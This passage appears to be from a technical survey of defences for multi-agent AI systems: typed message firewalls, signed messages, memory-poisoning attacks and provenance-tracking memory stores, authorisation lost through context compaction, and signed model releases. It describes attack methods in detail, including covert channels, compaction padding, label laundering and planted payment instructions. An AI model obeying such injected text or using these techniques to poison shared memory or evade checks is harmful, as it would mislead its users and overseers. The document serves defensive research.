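| GPT-5 | All three | 84.68% → 10.20% | 60.39% → 3.42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | All three | 72.89% → 16.77% | 10.66% → 4.19% |
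| Gemini 2.5 Flash | All three | 37.91% → 10.18% | 23.87% → 1.02% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Travel only | 67.16% → 9.18% | 32.58% → 2.33% |

These are large reductions, except for Claude Sonnet 4's security rate, which was already low and whose 95% intervals overlap slightly. The firewalls also worked for users whose conversations were not used to create the rules. On travel, 9.1% of privacy attacks on GPT-5 succeeded for these users, compared with 6.4% for users whose conversations were used, and the intervals overlap.

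The paper reports little or no loss of usefulness. With the firewalls, the quality ratings of GPT-5's plans rose slightly, but in the privacy tests the share of the task's required parts that its plans covered fell from 97% to 91%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that share rose from 83% to 93%.

In each test, one model played the assistant, the outside agent and the user's environment. Two of the benchmark's creators also built the firewalls. In the benchmark, the outside agent has instructions to drop an attack after a few turns of resistance. An attacker who had studied the schema and kept trying might do better.

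### Which firewall does the work

To separate the two parts, Abdelnabi and colleagues tested each alone, using GPT-5 on the travel tasks. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Firewalls in use | Privacy attacks | Security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88.5% ± 3.5 | 55.3% ± 9.9 |
| Data abstraction | 29.3% ± 6.1 | 30.8% ± 9.3 |
| Language conversion | 20.7% ± 5.5 | 1.1% ± 2.9 |
| Both | 7.8% ± 3.7 | 3.3% ± 4.0 |

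Both firewalls help against privacy attacks. Language conversion helps because it keeps many improper questions, such as a request for prescription details, from reaching the assistant. The intervals for the two firewalls overlap, so it's unclear which works better alone, but the combination clearly works better than either one.

Language conversion provides nearly all the protection against security attacks. Out of some 92 attacks, about one succeeded with language conversion alone and about three succeeded when data abstraction was added. The intervals overlap almost completely, so this difference is no evidence that the two firewalls interfere with each other.

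Another test compared both firewalls with an adaptation of AirGapAgent, an earlier defence that either passes a piece of data whole or blocks it. Privacy attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against AirGapAgent and 5.5% against the firewalls. Part of that gap comes from language conversion, which AirGapAgent lacks. The conversations of both users in the comparison had also shaped the rules. The 29.3% for data abstraction alone better indicates what coarser data adds.

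### Attacks that still succeeded

Abdelnabi and colleagues examined every remaining failure by hand. In most privacy failures, the assistant shared too much detail. For example, it mentioned rock climbing and scuba diving where the benchmark expected only "high-risk adventure activities". In other cases, a rule allowed a broad field, such as recent insurance claims, and the stored record contained specific items and amounts. They found no privacy failure in which an attacker defeated the verifier.

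About three-quarters of the security failures involved offers that the user didn't need, mostly in insurance. The outside agent proposed a genuine product with correctly typed details, and the assistant accepted it. The verifier checks whether an offer fits the schema, but the assistant has to judge whether it suits the user. In the remaining quarter, the assistant made the mistake without being influenced by the outside agent. One user asked it to tell a manager about some unavailable dates, and it also emailed the manager the holiday details.

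The firewall can also let false values through, a problem Abdelnabi and colleagues place outside their threat model. An outside agent can advertise a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night, and the verifier will accept the price. They concede that the firewall may make such an offer more convincing, because it removes sales talk that might have aroused suspicion. Checking prices against a trusted source would help. They also point to existing market protections against fraud, such as booking confirmations and legal liability.

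### How much a record can carry

Suppose a record has three possible room types, five star ratings and 1,000 prices. It can take

3 × 5 × 1,000 = 15,000

different values, so one record carries at most log₂ 15,000, or about 13.9 bits of information. A note of 200 keyboard characters could carry about 1,300 bits. The difference explains why a typed record leaves no room for the usual injected paragraph.

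The figure also limits how much of a secret one record can leak. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so a hijacked sender could encode a whole PIN in one record's room, rating and price if the receiver knew the encoding. Leaking a 128-bit key would take ten records.

This limit must count everything the sender can vary, including whether to leave a field out, because the verifier drops invalid fields instead of rejecting the whole record. That option raises the total to 4 × 6 × 1,001 = 24,024 values, or about 14.6 bits. Real schemas are much larger. The smallest learned schema has 112 keys, so it could carry 112 bits per message even if each key held only a yes or a no.

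*AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, lists other channels that fixed schemas leave open. A sender can encode information in the timing of its calls or in whether it makes a call. The paper suggests sending requests in fixed time windows, padding messages to a standard size and limiting their rate. These measures reduce how much information a sender can pass this way, but don't stop it entirely.

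Restricting a field to a few bits doesn't limit the harm an attacker can do with it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which describes the FIDES system, ranks data types by how much information they can hold. A FIDES policy may let an untrusted yes-or-no answer affect an important action because the attacker then has only one bit of influence, but the supplier in the overdue-invoice example needs only one bit.

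### Typed handoffs within one agent

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, apply the same idea between two models that serve one user. Their quarantined model reads untrusted text, as CaMeL's does, but it can send the acting model only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. The acting model can therefore respond to a document's content without reading the document.

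They built three agents this way and tested each against a fixed injection:

| Agent | What the acting model receives | Tasks solved | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores for each product review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling | A list of proposed time slots | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | Bug category, file and line numbers | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

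Typed values barely reduce an agent's performance when they capture what the task needs, as a list of time slots does. Bug reports are harder to reduce to typed values because the written explanation often matters. To recover some of that explanation, Jacob and colleagues had another model write three possible repair plans from only the typed values and a clean copy of the code. A judge that had read the report then returned the number of the best plan. The agent still solved a third fewer tasks, and designing the schema took considerable trial and error.

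Jacob and colleagues argue that numbers can't contain an injected command. A long list of numbers could still encode text that a model might decode, so they also cap the length of lists. The same reasoning supports setting a range for every number, but the published excerpt of the travel schema gives none for the price per night.

Like Abdelnabi's group, they exclude false information from their threat model. A reviewer can't order the shopping agent to leave the page, but can write a dishonest review that produces a low score. The agent uses the median score across all reviews, which limits the effect of one dishonest reviewer but not of a majority.

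The scheduling agent has a weakness that the test couldn't detect. The system hides a new meeting's description from the acting model but copies it into the user's calendar, which the acting model can read. Unless the system hides the description there too, the acting model could read an injection in it when handling the next meeting request.

### Between agents of one fleet

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) points out that messages within an organisation also need a boundary, because agents forward, summarise and store them. A typed boundary would stop a worm that spreads as text, because no field could hold a copy of it.

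Some messages in the three-agent company would easily fit a schema. For example, the coding agent could ask the cloud-administration agent for a list of servers by choosing "test" or "production". Negotiation can also fit a schema. *LLM-X* (2026), a message exchange for personal agents, has separate types for calls for proposals, offers, replies and acknowledgements, and a gateway checks each message against its schema before delivery.

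A customer's bug report is harder to reduce to typed fields. The reader agent could send the product, version and error code this way, but the coding agent may also need the customer's description of what went wrong. If the schema includes a free-text field for that description, an attacker can write instructions in it. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) warns that an attacker can similarly hide instructions in the metadata of a valid structured message, where a filter that scans only the main content misses them.

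*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) accepts that some tasks need free text and proposes two checks. The firewall first validates a message's structure, then a quarantined language model checks its meaning against the user's policies and the sender's authority. This design is more flexible, but an attacker may be able to persuade the quarantined model, so free text lacks the guarantee that typed fields have.

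A fleet should also keep identifiers in its internal messages. The travel firewall restores a hotel's real name in outgoing messages, which is safe when the name goes back only to the agent that supplied it. If the assistant passed hotel_3 to another agent in the fleet and the code restored the name on the way, that agent would read the attacker's text.

A correctly typed message can still contain a harmful request, such as one to delete a storage unit that is in use, so the rules on delegated permissions have to apply as well.

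There is little evidence on how well this works in networks of agents. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested one assistant with one outside service and left larger networks as an open problem. They also expect their approach to work less well for programming and open-ended collaboration, where more fields would have to hold text. Jacob and colleagues give some idea of how much typed fields hinder programming, but they tested a handoff inside one system. Neither group measured how far an infection travels through a chain of agents with typed boundaries, or how much legitimate cooperation those boundaries block.

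*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) comes closest to testing a fleet. It ran 14 types of attack on six agents that analyse financial documents, using three older models. One defence checked every message at each agent's boundary for structure, length and signs of instructions. It reduced the success rate of injections through tool results from 43% to 9.5%, but left the rate for messages between agents at 31%, although one would expect it to help most with those messages. The paper doesn't explain this. Because the defence combined a schema check with a classifier and still passed text, the result is weak evidence of how a firewall that passes only typed values would perform.

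### What a signature adds

Paul and Nandy also tested signed messages. The sender's harness signs each message with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows which agent's key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The check can stop an outsider from posing as the coding agent, and it exposes web page text that imitates an internal message.

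A valid signature doesn't show that a message's content is safe. If a stranger's email persuades the reader agent that some storage is obsolete, the harness signs the resulting message with the reader agent's real key, even though the storage may still be in use.

It is therefore surprising that, in Paul and Nandy's tests, signing messages and recording their origin cut injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%. They argue that injected instructions cannot forge a signature. But one of the attacks they say signing prevents is a compromised agent that puts instructions in its own output, and that agent doesn't need to forge a signature. The reduction probably came from the origin records or from the way the test delivered its attacks, which used a fixed set of 50 texts per type. The paper's totals are also inconsistent. It gives an overall success rate of 4.2% with all its defences combined,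 but its category rates average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types.

Signatures are still useful to a typed firewall, which has to know who sent a message to choose the right schema. The company could let the reader agent send only bug reports and let the coding agent ask for server lists. Without signatures, a hijacked reader agent could claim to be the coding agent and use the coding agent's wider schema. Each signed message should also include the task and a number that the sender never reuses, so an attacker can't resend an old valid request.

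## Checking what enters shared memory

A message firewall does not check text that one agent saves to shared memory and another later loads, such as the reader agent's note about obsolete storage. When the harness loads that note into the cloud-administration agent's prompt, the prompt does not show that the claim came from a stranger's email.

Saving a note is therefore a security decision. An ordinary prompt injection has to be in the prompt every time it works, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that memory poisoning needs only one successful write, because the agent later treats the entry as existing knowledge.

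### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues separate four channels through which agents write lasting memory.

| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit write | An instruction to remember something | The instruction itself |
| Write prompted by the system | Any incoming text, under a standing rule such as "save relevant information" | The model's view of what fits the rule |
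| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model's summary of the session |
| Experience to procedure | A finished task or a recovery from an error | The model's view of which steps are worth reusing |

Each channel is open to a different attack. An attack on explicit writes can use a web page containing an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication. An attack through the standing rule doesn't require a command. For example, a network guide might describe re-entering one's password at a certain address as standard procedure for staying on the Wi-Fi, and the agent would save this as a useful fact.

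Compaction shortens a long session into a summary, and a summarising model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. An attacker can therefore repeat a claim in several places, then add enough padding to trigger compaction while the claim is still in the context window. In the last channel, the attacker inserts an extra step into a task that the agent then saves as a skill. Some agents keep refining their skills and count every error-free run as confirmation, which further entrenches the harmful step.

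Dash and colleagues tested these attacks on OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. Their benchmark has 3,240 attack cases. After each task, a language model checks whether the attacker's instruction is in the agent's memory. If it is, the agent gets a related question in a new session to test whether it follows the instruction.

The attacks got into memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. The gap was widest for false facts that contained no command, at 8% and 65%. Stored entries then influenced the later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Hermes has a looser rule about what to save and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches memory only when the model calls the search. Saving and loading memories more readily made the agent easier to poison, although two agents on one model are weak evidence for a general rule.

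Detectors built for prompt injection missed many of these attacks. The best of the four tested, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with recognisable patterns but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary content. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help.

No detector can recognise every harmful entry when it is written. *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, includes attacks that work only when the agent retrieves several entries together, or only in a certain context. Suppose one note records that volume 7 holds old test data and another that cleanups should remove old test data. Each is plausible, but together they lead the agent to delete volume 7. A filter strict enough to block both notes would also block many useful entries.

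### From a stored entry to a harmful action

Early attacks required a good deal of access. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker writes directly to the agent's memory or knowledge base, and the agent retrieves the planted entries whenever a query contains a chosen trigger. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentPoison succeeded more than 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the data poisoned. MINJA (2025) needs no access to the store. The attacker only sends queries, and the agent saves the malicious records through its own record-keeping.

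The attacker in *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) has even less control and can change only a document that the user shows to the assistant. The attacker tries to make the assistant store a false memory about the user, which lies dormant until a later conversation. One language model wrote reusable attack templates and another criticised the failed attempts, until the templates worked across many documents.

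With the best template, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 99.8% of 500 tests about preferences and behaviour. When a simpler attack hid the same goals in a fake user review, the rate was 4.2%, so the success rate depends heavily on the attacker's effort. The success rate also depends on the model and the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64% of the false memories about behaviour, but only 6.5% of those meant to change an agent's actions, such as where it uploads files.

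In separate tests of the later stages, once the harness had retrieved a false memory, agents took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations on related tasks, depending on the model. On unrelated tasks, they did so in 6% to 17% of evaluations.

It is tempting to multiply 99.8% by 89% and conclude that the whole attack works almost nine times in ten. The correct formula is

P(attack works) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, given stored) × P(acted on, given stored and retrieved).

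The rates for successive stages can be multiplied only if each is measured on the cases that passed the previous stage, with the same model and the same kind of goal. Here, the 99.8% is the rate at which GPT-5.5 stored preferences, while the 89% is the rate at which Gemini 3.1 Pro acted on memories about tools. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested retrieval and use on the same set of goals for every model, including goals that a given model would rarely have stored. This was reasonable, because Claude stored too few of the agentic memories to test on their own, but a model may behave differently with the memories it does store.

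Multiplying a single model's success rates at each stage can overstate how often the whole attack works. For agentic goals, the rates with GPT-5.4 were 97% for storage by the model, 98% for retrieval by the harness and 83% for action by the agent, which multiply to 79%. When Pulipaka and colleagues linked the stages, no model exceeded 66%, and the lowest rate was 3%. For goals about behaviour, the linked rates ranged from 41% to 74%. All these rates are for related tasks. On unrelated tasks, the attack worked at most 5% of the time.

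In the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, by contrast, the second rate is calculated over the cases in which the first stage succeeded, so the two rates can be multiplied within one type of attack. Explicit commands worked from start to finish in about 8% of cases on OpenClaw (18% × 44%) and about 37% on Hermes (43% × 86%).

### A write through a checkpoint

A mediated memory write takes the decision to save away from the model. Take the stranger's email, which claims that volume 7 is obsolete. The reader agent asks to save this, and the harness attaches a label before anything reaches the store:

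- origin: an email from outside the company
- author: the reader agent
- owner: the support team, which may correct or delete the entry
- type: a claim about storage

The harness fills in the origin label because it has a record of which tool returned the text. If the model supplied the label, an instruction in an email could lead it to write "approved by the operations team".

A fixed rule then limits which types each origin may create. Outside text may become a claim, but not a policy ("delete obsolete volumes without asking") or an authorisation ("the deletion of volume 7 is approved"). The harness rejects those two types immediately and quarantines the claim, so that agents can find it but not act on it. Ordinary code might check the claim against the cloud provider's record of which volumes are in use, or an employee might confirm it. The harness commits the entry as usable only after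 it passes a check like this, and stores it with its label in a form that the agents can't edit.

The system has to check an entry again when it leads to an action, because an attacker can phrase an authorisation as a claim, and two harmless claims can combine into a harmful one. So when the cloud-administration agent requests the deletion of volume 7, a gate looks up where the volume's name came from. If the source is still a stranger's email, the gate blocks the call. Dash and colleagues recommend narrow write rules, records of origin and quarantine, but they did not test them.

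These checks fail if the label disappears when an agent rewrites the text. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering. An agent reads a web page, describes it in its own words and saves the result, which looks like the agent's own harmless note. Louck proposes tying the authority to act to an entry's true origin and passing that origin on to everything derived from the entry, including the output of a trusted tool that merely repeats it.

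### MemLineage: signed entries and a record of descent

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, built a memory system in which every entry carries its content, its writer, a trust level and a list of its parents, the earlier entries that influenced it. The whole record is signed with the writer's private key, so changing the trust level breaks the signature. A fingerprint of each entry also goes into an append-only log like those browsers use to audit website certificates. To delete an entry, the harness adds a deletion marker, and the original line stays in the log.

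Trust levels run from 0, for the user's own input, to 3, for external content, so a higher number means less trust. Each link from a parent p to a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 that estimates how much p influenced c. The new entry's level is

trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the operator sets. If the email has level 3 and strongly influenced the reader agent's note, the note gets level 3. So does a weekly summary that draws on the note. Ouyang and Hou prove that the label reaches the end of any chain in which every link is above the threshold.

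Before a stored entry enters a prompt, the harness verifies its signature and its place in the log, then attaches its trust level in a form that the gate can read. When the agent calls a sensitive tool, the gate checks which entries the arguments came from. Each tool has rules for which sources may supply each argument. For example, an outsider's to-do item may appear in the prompt, but the recipient of a payment must come from a trusted bill or the user. If an argument came from a source the rules don't allow, the gate can refuse the call, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or replace the value with one from a trusted source.

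Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with signatures alone on three scripted attacks:

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants an entry with a trigger | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| A poisoned entry arrives under the agent's own key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent summarises outside text and saves the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

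Signatures fail in the last two rows for the same reason they fail on signed messages between agents. A script played both the attacker and the agent, so each cell is a check of the design's logic, not a success rate.

Tests with live models were small. In one, the model summarised an outside document in the first session and saw only the summary in the second. GPT-5.3-Codex made the harmful call in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage, although the 95% interval for the rate with MemLineage extends to 16%. GPT-5.4-mini made the call in 2 of 10 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. GPT-5.2 never made the call under any condition.

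The MemLineage paper also tests the gate on six banking cases from AgentDojo, using an agent set up to trust whatever its tools returned. All six attacks succeeded without MemLineage and none succeeded with it. When the gate only refused, the agent completed two of the six user tasks, the same number as without a defence. When the gate replaced bad values with trusted ones, the agent completed four. The trusted values came from the benchmark's correct answers, but a company would need a bank connection or an approved contact list to supply them.

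Verifying eight retrieved entries took about 0.7 milliseconds and a write took 0.2 milliseconds, both negligible next to the time a language-model call takes.

### When a parent goes missing

MemLineage depends on knowing which entries influenced a new one. The simplest method gives weight 1 to everything that was in the prompt. Ouyang and Hou used it for the scripted comparison, and it misses nothing that the harness saw, but it also labels many entries as untrusted that owe nothing to the outside text. A more selective method asks a second language model to score each parent's influence, at the cost of an extra call per write. (They describe a method based on the model's internal attention as well, but report no results for it.)

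A scoring model can lose track over several rewrites. Suppose it gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the one before. The weight of link k is then

w(k) = 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1).

With a threshold of 0.3, the fourth link still counts, at 0.31, but the fifth falls to 0.22, so the label stops there. By default, MemLineage gives an entry with no strong parent the best trust level rather than "unknown", so after five rounds of rewriting, a stranger's email becomes trusted memory.

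Ouyang and Hou tried this and two quicker routes. In one, the agent saved a note without recording the outside text as a parent. In the other, the outside text scored 0.2 while trusted parents scored high. All three got past the default settings. The signatures and the log don't help here, because the record is authentic but incomplete.

Stricter settings blocked all three. One of these settings refuses any sensitive action based on an entry without recorded parents. It also blocked one of four harmless test workflows, in which the user saves a reminder to send an email and the agent later acts on it. That is probably acceptable for a store that feeds an agent with cloud credentials, since the user can confirm the reminder.

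### One untrusted record among ten

A summary with mixed sources is the harder problem. Suppose the cloud-administration agent summarises ten records about storage volumes that are ready for deletion. Nine come from the provider's own inventory. The tenth, the reader agent's note about volume 7, came from the stranger.

| How the label behaves | The nine sound volumes | Volume 7 |
|---|---|---|
| It spreads to the whole summary | The agent can't act on any of them | Deletion blocked |
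| It disappears | The agent can delete them | The attacker gets it deleted |
| It stays with each record | The agent can delete them | Deletion blocked |

If the label spreads, one email makes nine good records unusable for the cleanup, and an attacker who only wants to cause disruption could do this on purpose. If the label disappears, the attacker's claim is trusted as much as the provider's inventory. A scoring model can drop the label even when the software works correctly, because a single record from the email among ten may well score below the threshold.

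The untrusted label spreads further with each layer of summaries. If 10% of records are untrusted and each summary draws on ten at random, the share of summaries with an untrusted source is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A summary of ten such summaries draws on 100 records, so the chance that at least one is untrusted is 1 − 0.9^100, or more than 99.99%. Before long, nearly everything in the store has the label, and employees have a reason to turn the check off so they can get work done.

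Keeping a label on each record avoids both outcomes, as long as the summary is a list. Ouyang and Hou compared this approach with labelling the whole prompt on 13 scripted requests that mixed trusted and untrusted sources. Both methods blocked every value from the attacker, but labelling the whole prompt blocked all 13 actions, while labelling individual arguments allowed 9.

A summary written as a paragraph has no separate records to label. If it reads "most of the old volumes are idle", nobody can tell how much of the claim rests on the email. Summaries can also make a claim look firmer than it was. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which an agent's stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had. The safest arrangement is to keep the original records and let agents use the summary only for reading. Before deleting a volume, an agent must check that volume's original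 record.

### PerMIT and ClawMMU

Two other designs avoid estimating influence. *PerMIT*, by Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), keeps untrusted memory away from the acting model, much as CaMeL does with values within one task. A quarantined model searches the store and gives the agent a reference instead of the text. The agent must pass a confirmation gate to read the text or send it to a sensitive tool. The gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person, a language model or both can decide whether to allow the request.

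Jiang and colleagues prove two properties and use the Lean proof assistant to check the proofs for the single-user case. The first is that every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or an exact value that someone confirmed for that tool. The second is that the agent behaves identically in two runs with the same typed input and random choices but different hidden untrusted memory, provided the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both.

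The proofs therefore shift all the risk to the gate, where a wrong decision can have far-reaching effects. A confirmation covers a value and a tool, but isn't limited to a particular task, purpose or date. If an employee confirms an account number for one refund, the agent can later use it with the same payment tool for something else without asking. Confirming a value also doesn't make it correct. On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which planted text lies dormant until a later session, Jiang and colleagues observed no successful attacks, even when a language model made the gate's decisions.

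*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme, not yet built, modelled on the hardware that checks a program's access to computer memory. Each piece of memory has an owner, a scope, a list of origins and a level of authority. Web pages and tool results enter at the lowest level, called Evidence. The model may read Evidence, but values from it can't drive an action.

Anything derived from several inputs gets the lowest authority among them. The model counts as a lowest-authority input because injected text can steer what it writes. Everything the model saves therefore keeps the label Evidence until the owner approves it, and no scoring model can remove that label.

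Hu and colleagues follow a forged invoice through the system. The agent fetches the invoice, which contains a request to send all future payments to a new account, and saves a summary. Weeks later, it retrieves the summary and proposes a payment. The account number traces back to Evidence, so the harness blocks the payment unless the owner approves it. If the owner reports the invoice as forged, the invoice's counter goes from 0 to 1. The summary still records 0, so the harness treats it as out of date the next time an agent loads it. The current counters are stored outside the agent's saved states, so restoring an old state doesn't make the summary valid again.

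| | MemLineage | PerMIT | ClawMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the acting model read untrusted memory? | Yes, with a label | Only after confirmation | Yes, with a label |
| Status of a note that the model writes | The worst level among its strong parents | Untrusted if it derives from outside text | Evidence until the owner approves it |
| If the source of a value is unknown | Trusted by default | Needs confirmation for sensitive tools | Lowest authority |
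| Evidence | Scripted tests and small live ones | Machine-checked proofs and benchmark tests | None yet |

ClawMMU's rules are the simplest to reason about, but they probably require the most approvals. In the ten-record example, the summary counts as Evidence even if all ten records are sound, because a model wrote it. The owner can grant a standing permission, such as to pay the rent each month, but it lapses whenever untrusted content is in the prompt. The design's usefulness depends on how often owners would have to approve an action, which Hu and colleagues plan to measure.

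### Promotion from private to shared memory

Moving an entry from private to shared memory, called promotion, should have its own check because it exposes other agents to any error in the entry.

In Jiang and colleagues' design, each confirmation at the gate also counts as a signed endorsement of that exact entry for that tool. Each identity can endorse an entry only once. When an entry receives a set number of recent endorsements, it becomes available to everyone without further confirmation.

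A single rejection freezes an entry's promotion and sends the entry to a panel of the next eligible users who need it. The panel removes the entry if enough members reject it and clears it if enough accept it. If a single rejection could delete an entry, an attacker could remove useful knowledge by rejecting everything.

The benefit of requiring several endorsements depends on whether the endorsers make independent mistakes. Suppose promotion takes three endorsements, and each endorser wrongly accepts a poisoned entry 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept it with probability 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. If all three are agents running the same model with the same instructions, they may well make the same mistakes, and the probability could be close to 5%. Many company fleets are probably closer to the second case. A fleet operator also issues all the identities,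 so an attacker who can create agents can create endorsers.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under explicit assumptions, the risk of promoting poisoned content to the shared tier falls as the community grows, while the work for each user does not increase. In their experiments, up to 90 agents built shared knowledge bases with no human involved. None of the direct injections they tried reached the shared tier, and new agents did significantly better on unseen telecom support tasks with the shared knowledge than without it. A false fact that reads like ordinary experience would be harder for the endorsers to catch than a direct injection.

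### Limits lost in compaction

Compaction can also change what an agent is allowed to do. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents. Every time, the harness inserted the summary into the conversation as a user message. Any software that treats the latest user message as the user's request would therefore treat the summary as that request.

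Progent bases its first policy on the user's request. Fei and colleagues had it write a new policy for each request, because the agent completed only 12% of later tasks with one fixed policy, compared with 68% with new ones. In their example, a user asks how much they spent in March, and one of the transactions contains a planted instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user's question doesn't call for one. When the session gets too long, it is summarized, and the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then treats the summary as the user's request and writes a policy that permits a single payment to the attacker.

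No component malfunctioned. The summary was accurate and Progent enforced the policy it had, but the record of who had said what was lost.

Better summaries solve only part of the problem. When summarising, leading models often flagged injected instructions as suspicious but rarely flagged a false account number in what looked like an ordinary notice. In one test, the user had stated the correct account and then asked the agent to pay the rent, while a planted notice gave a different account. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's own words never allowed it.

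Fei and colleagues prove why no summariser can fully solve this. Let p_L be the probability that a system which sees only text accepts a value from a genuine record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forgery. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV,

where TV measures how much the two kinds of text differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If the attacker copies the format of real rent notices perfectly, TV is 0, and the system must accept forged notices as often as real ones.

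Leaving account numbers out of the summary isn't enough either. With a prompt that suppressed them, policies still allowed the attacker's payment in 41% of banking runs. If the right recipient is missing from the summary, the policy may allow payments to anyone. Any limit the user set early in a session can be lost the same way. If the cloud-administration agent's user writes "never touch the finance volumes" and the summary omits it, the next policy has no basis for that ban.

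Fei and colleagues propose letting the agent continue from the summary while giving the policy writer only the user's own messages, word for word. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each message on arrival. After compaction, a gate checks that the tags are valid, the messages are in order and none is missing. An attacker could otherwise replay an old, genuine request out of order or drop a later cancellation. If any check fails, the agent gets an empty policy and can do nothing until the problem is fixed.

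In 40 attacked AgentDojo runs with this gate, no action by the attacker went through. The gate also withstood eight attacks designed against it, including replays of old messages through files that the agent could write. An attacker can still trigger the empty policy and stop the work. If the user writes "pay the account in the notice", the request itself contains no account number, so the gate can't distinguish a forged notice from a real one unless the harness can authenticate the notice's source.

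## Signed releases of models, prompts, skills and tool definitions

Every checkpoint described so far consists of software and a settings file that someone has to install. An attacker who can replace Progent's policy file, or the gate in front of the memory store, doesn't have to get past that checkpoint. Signed releases guard against such replacements. They matter just as much for models, prompts and skills, because an organisation copies these to many agents at once.

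### Hashes, signatures and build attestations

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A hash doesn't show who made a file, and an attacker who replaces a download can also replace the hash published beside it. Publishers therefore sign the hash, much as a harness can sign messages between agents. Since a model usually consists of several files, the tool described in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* hashes each file and lists the paths and hashes in a manifest. One signature on the manifest covers all the files.

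A build attestation is a signed record of how a file was built. It identifies the source code, the build service and the hash of the result. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of standards for such records, calls them provenance. With an attestation, a company can reject a file that someone built on a laptop, even if that person had the right signing key.

### What an agent release contains

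Matsuoka advises organisations to record a hash or signed version of every part of a deployed agent and to treat a change to any part as a new release.

| Part | What it does | What an altered copy could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold the numbers the model computes with | Follow a hidden rule when a trigger appears |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of weights for a special purpose | The same, with the base weights untouched |
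| Tokenizer | Splits text into the units the model processes | Change what the model receives |
| Chat template | Arranges instructions and messages into one text | Insert an instruction into every prompt |
| Standing prompts | Set the agent's role and rules | Add a lasting rule |
| Harness | Runs tools and holds credentials | Skip the checks |
| Skills and plugins | Add instructions and code | Run code with the agent's access |
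| Tool definitions | Describe each tool to the model | Steer the model into misusing another tool |
| Policy | Sets what the checkpoints allow | Permit a forbidden call |

A signature on only the weights covers one of these nine rows. If the publisher keeps the tokenizer and chat template in the same directory, the manifest can cover those too. The other parts often come from different publishers, who update them on their own schedules. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, notes that the team that trains a model generally doesn't deploy it. The three-agent company would therefore need to write and sign its own manifest for each complete agent.

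If the company fine-tunes a model or compresses its weights to save memory, the file changes and the developer's signature no longer matches. Whoever made the change has to sign the new file, and should record the original's hash so that others can trace the new file back to it.

Some weight formats can also run ordinary code when loaded. Matsuoka cites a 2024 report of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, one of which opened a remote shell on the user's machine. A signature doesn't make such a format safe, so Matsuoka recommends formats that can hold only numbers.

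### From build to rollback

Suppose the company prepares release 12 of its cloud-administration agent. A build service assembles the parts from reviewed source files and produces an attestation. Then a person or the build service signs the manifest.

A private key that a team keeps for years can leak. Sigstore, an open signing service, avoids this with temporary keys. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to that identity. Sigstore's *Security model* also describes a public signature log, where people can check for signatures made in their name without their knowledge.

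*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that signs models of any format and size, through Sigstore or with an organisation's own keys. OpenSSF (2025) announced a matching specification in June, with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, among others. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) lists the tool's October release as alpha software.

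The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the model files, the signature, the expected signer and that signer's identity provider. The expected signer matters because anyone can get a valid signature under their own name. A harness that checked only for a valid signature would accept an attacker's model if the attacker had signed it.

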